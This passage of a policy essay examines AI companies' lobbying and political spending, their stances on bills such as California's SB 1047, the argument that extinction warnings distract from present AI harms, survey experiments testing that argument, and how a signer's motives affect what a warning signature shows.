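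The increase continued over the summer. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying from July to September, 61% more than in the same months of 2025. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company. Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement, and Mark Zuckerberg has mocked the industry's doom talk, so a company can seek influence in Washington without warning about extinction.

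These sums don't show which side a company was on. US lobbying disclosures list the subjects lobbyists raised but not what they asked for. Anthropic's subjects in the spring included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Amodei publicly supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. Those limits would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so lobbying for them would not show whether the company was acting on its stated beliefs or its interests.

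A company's position on a particular bill is more informative than its executives' signatures on an open letter. According to TIME, OpenAI argued to European officials in 2022 that the AI Act should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. The following year, Altman asked the US Senate to create a licensing agency. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train, arguing that Congress should make such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments to the same bill, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

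OpenAI's record comes close to the second sign of capture. Altman could consistently want federal licences for future systems while objecting to strict rules for GPT-3 or to a state law. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047 when it had a real chance of becoming law, even though the bill exempted nearly every small company and covered the kind of model Altman had warned about. This makes it hard to believe that OpenAI was mainly trying to burden start-ups. It looks more like a company that supports the general idea of regulation but resists specific proposals.

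Election money from the AI industry has gone to both supporters and opponents of AI safety laws. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 midterms. One of those groups, Leading the Future, campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour such laws. Brockman has since joined Altman in proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. He may have changed his mind, but anyone judging that proposal should know that he earlier funded Leading the Future.

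Critics often treat the industry as a single actor. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", although the same article says that some companies favour more oversight. *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the campaign group Public Citizen accused the industry of hypocrisy for warning about cyberattacks after blocking regulation. That complaint is reasonable for some companies, but it fits poorly when a company has lobbied for safety rules.

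### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

The pause letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots" because it describes the models as stitching words together without understanding them. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published on March 31, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) criticized the letter for ignoring harm that AI companies were already causing. They named worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

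They agreed with some of the letter's demands, including watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, and to answer for what their products generate. They also objected to who was speaking, and thought that artists, gig workers, content moderators and migrants facing automated border controls should help decide what happens to AI, not just technology executives and the academics who depend on their money.

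Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the letter focused on the wrong version of each problem. It warned of deliberate propaganda, but they worried more about people trusting chatbots that make mistakes. The news site CNET had found errors in 41 of the 77 financial articles it drafted with an automated tool. The letter asked whether machines should take all the jobs, while workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT were earning less than $2 an hour. It also warned of losing control of civilisation, when hackers could already trick chatbots into leaking confidential information.

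An editorial in Nature, reproduced by the AI Now Institute, argues that letters from industry leaders let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that very capable AI could pose extreme risks but argues that researchers with limited resources should deal with more urgent harms first.

Swoboda and colleagues broke the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

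- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation;
- it lets companies steer public debate towards future risks;
- it leads politicians to concentrate on future AI when they propose laws.

The second premise is that a discussion with these effects distracts people from the harm AI does today. The paper examines whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

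The reply to the point about politicians is the most convincing. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk. The reply about executives is also fair, since tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates too, usually by playing risks down. The evidence that companies don't steer debate towards the future is much weaker. The main example is Google's chief executive calling his company's biased image generator "unacceptable", but he had little choice once the pictures were in the news.

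The reconstruction also makes the argument easier to defeat than it should be, because a critic doesn't need all four effects. It would be enough if politicians neglected present harms. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are likely. For example, a company could spend its safety budget on removing bias from its training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction. One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute.

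*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) argues more broadly that stories about AI's inevitable future narrow the policies people consider. It applies this claim to enthusiasts and critics of present harms as well as to people who warn of extinction. The paper studies one text from each camp, so it can show how each camp thinks but not what governments did as a result.

### What the experiments can and can't show

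The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings made people more worried about extinction, but the researchers designed them mainly to test the distraction argument. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. The samples came from an online panel and were balanced by gender and ideology. Participants rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits.

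If extinction headlines were a distraction, people who read them should have rated the immediate risks lower than the control group did. In the first experiment, these readers rated AI's capability to cause immediate harm 0.18 points higher on a five-point scale. In the second, their ratings of how serious that harm would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce the fall. People thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than a catastrophe, whatever they had read.

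This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make the public stop caring about bias or job losses. But legislators have limited time, whereas a survey participant can give every risk a ten. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. After a public warning, it might add four hearings on extinction and keep the original ten. Or it might still hold only ten and give four of them to extinction, cutting the time for present harms by 40%. The survey answers could be identical in both cases, so someone would have to count hearings, staff and bills before and after the warnings to find out which happened.

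The actions of governments and funders in late 2023 give a rough idea of how attention was divided between AI's current harms and possible catastrophes. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as the most powerful models. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work that mostly concerns AI's current effects. But at the Bletchley summit, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt largely with catastrophes. The organisers explained that other international bodies were already working on bias and misinformation, which is a reasonable division of labour if those bodies get results.

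Kayser-Bril thinks the distraction worked in Brussels. Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction sentence in a 2023 speech, and he writes that she pushed to water down much of the AI Act a few months later. But the act that became law in 2024 still regulated everyday uses of AI such as hiring and policing. The European Commission made its main proposal to loosen the act in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, and said the changes were needed to simplify rules and help European companies compete.

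### Does a motive make a warning false?

Robert O'Callahan, a programmer, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because he agreed with it. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) complains that some people look for ulterior motives in anyone who supports AI regulation. He knows some of the other signatories and believes they are sincere. Sincere people can still benefit from what they ask for, however. O'Callahan also suspects that the accusations come partly from fear, because it would be disturbing if the signatories meant what they said. Here he speculates about his critics' motives, which is what he objects to them doing, and their fears have no bearing on whether they are right.

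Critics have tended to overlook the many signatories of other letters who had no stake in an AI company. Hanna and Bender described the signatories of the extinction statement as "hundreds of industry leaders", and Goudarzi (2023) attributed it to "industry professionals". But a nonprofit published the statement, and neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, whose names came first on the list, worked for an AI company at the time.

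A signer's motive affects how much evidence a signature provides. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous. A professor with nothing to gain would sign a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Out of 100 equally likely situations, the professor signs in 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and 9 of the 90 safe ones, so a signature should raise the reader's estimate to 50%. An executive who expects to profit from the warning might sign 90% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it isn't. The executive then signs in 9 dangerous situations and 54 safe ones, so a signature should raise the reader's estimate to only about 14%.

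Because AI executives have a profit motive, their signatures on these warnings are weak evidence of danger. They aren't evidence of safety, though, and the executives' motive doesn't make a professor's signature less informative.

The same caution applies to people who dismiss the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues note that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculation about future AI. Meta was giving away the weights of its models at the time and had a lot to lose from rules on powerful AI. Clegg made nearly the same argument as Gebru, who has spent years criticising companies like Meta, and his employer's interests are no reason to think she is wrong.
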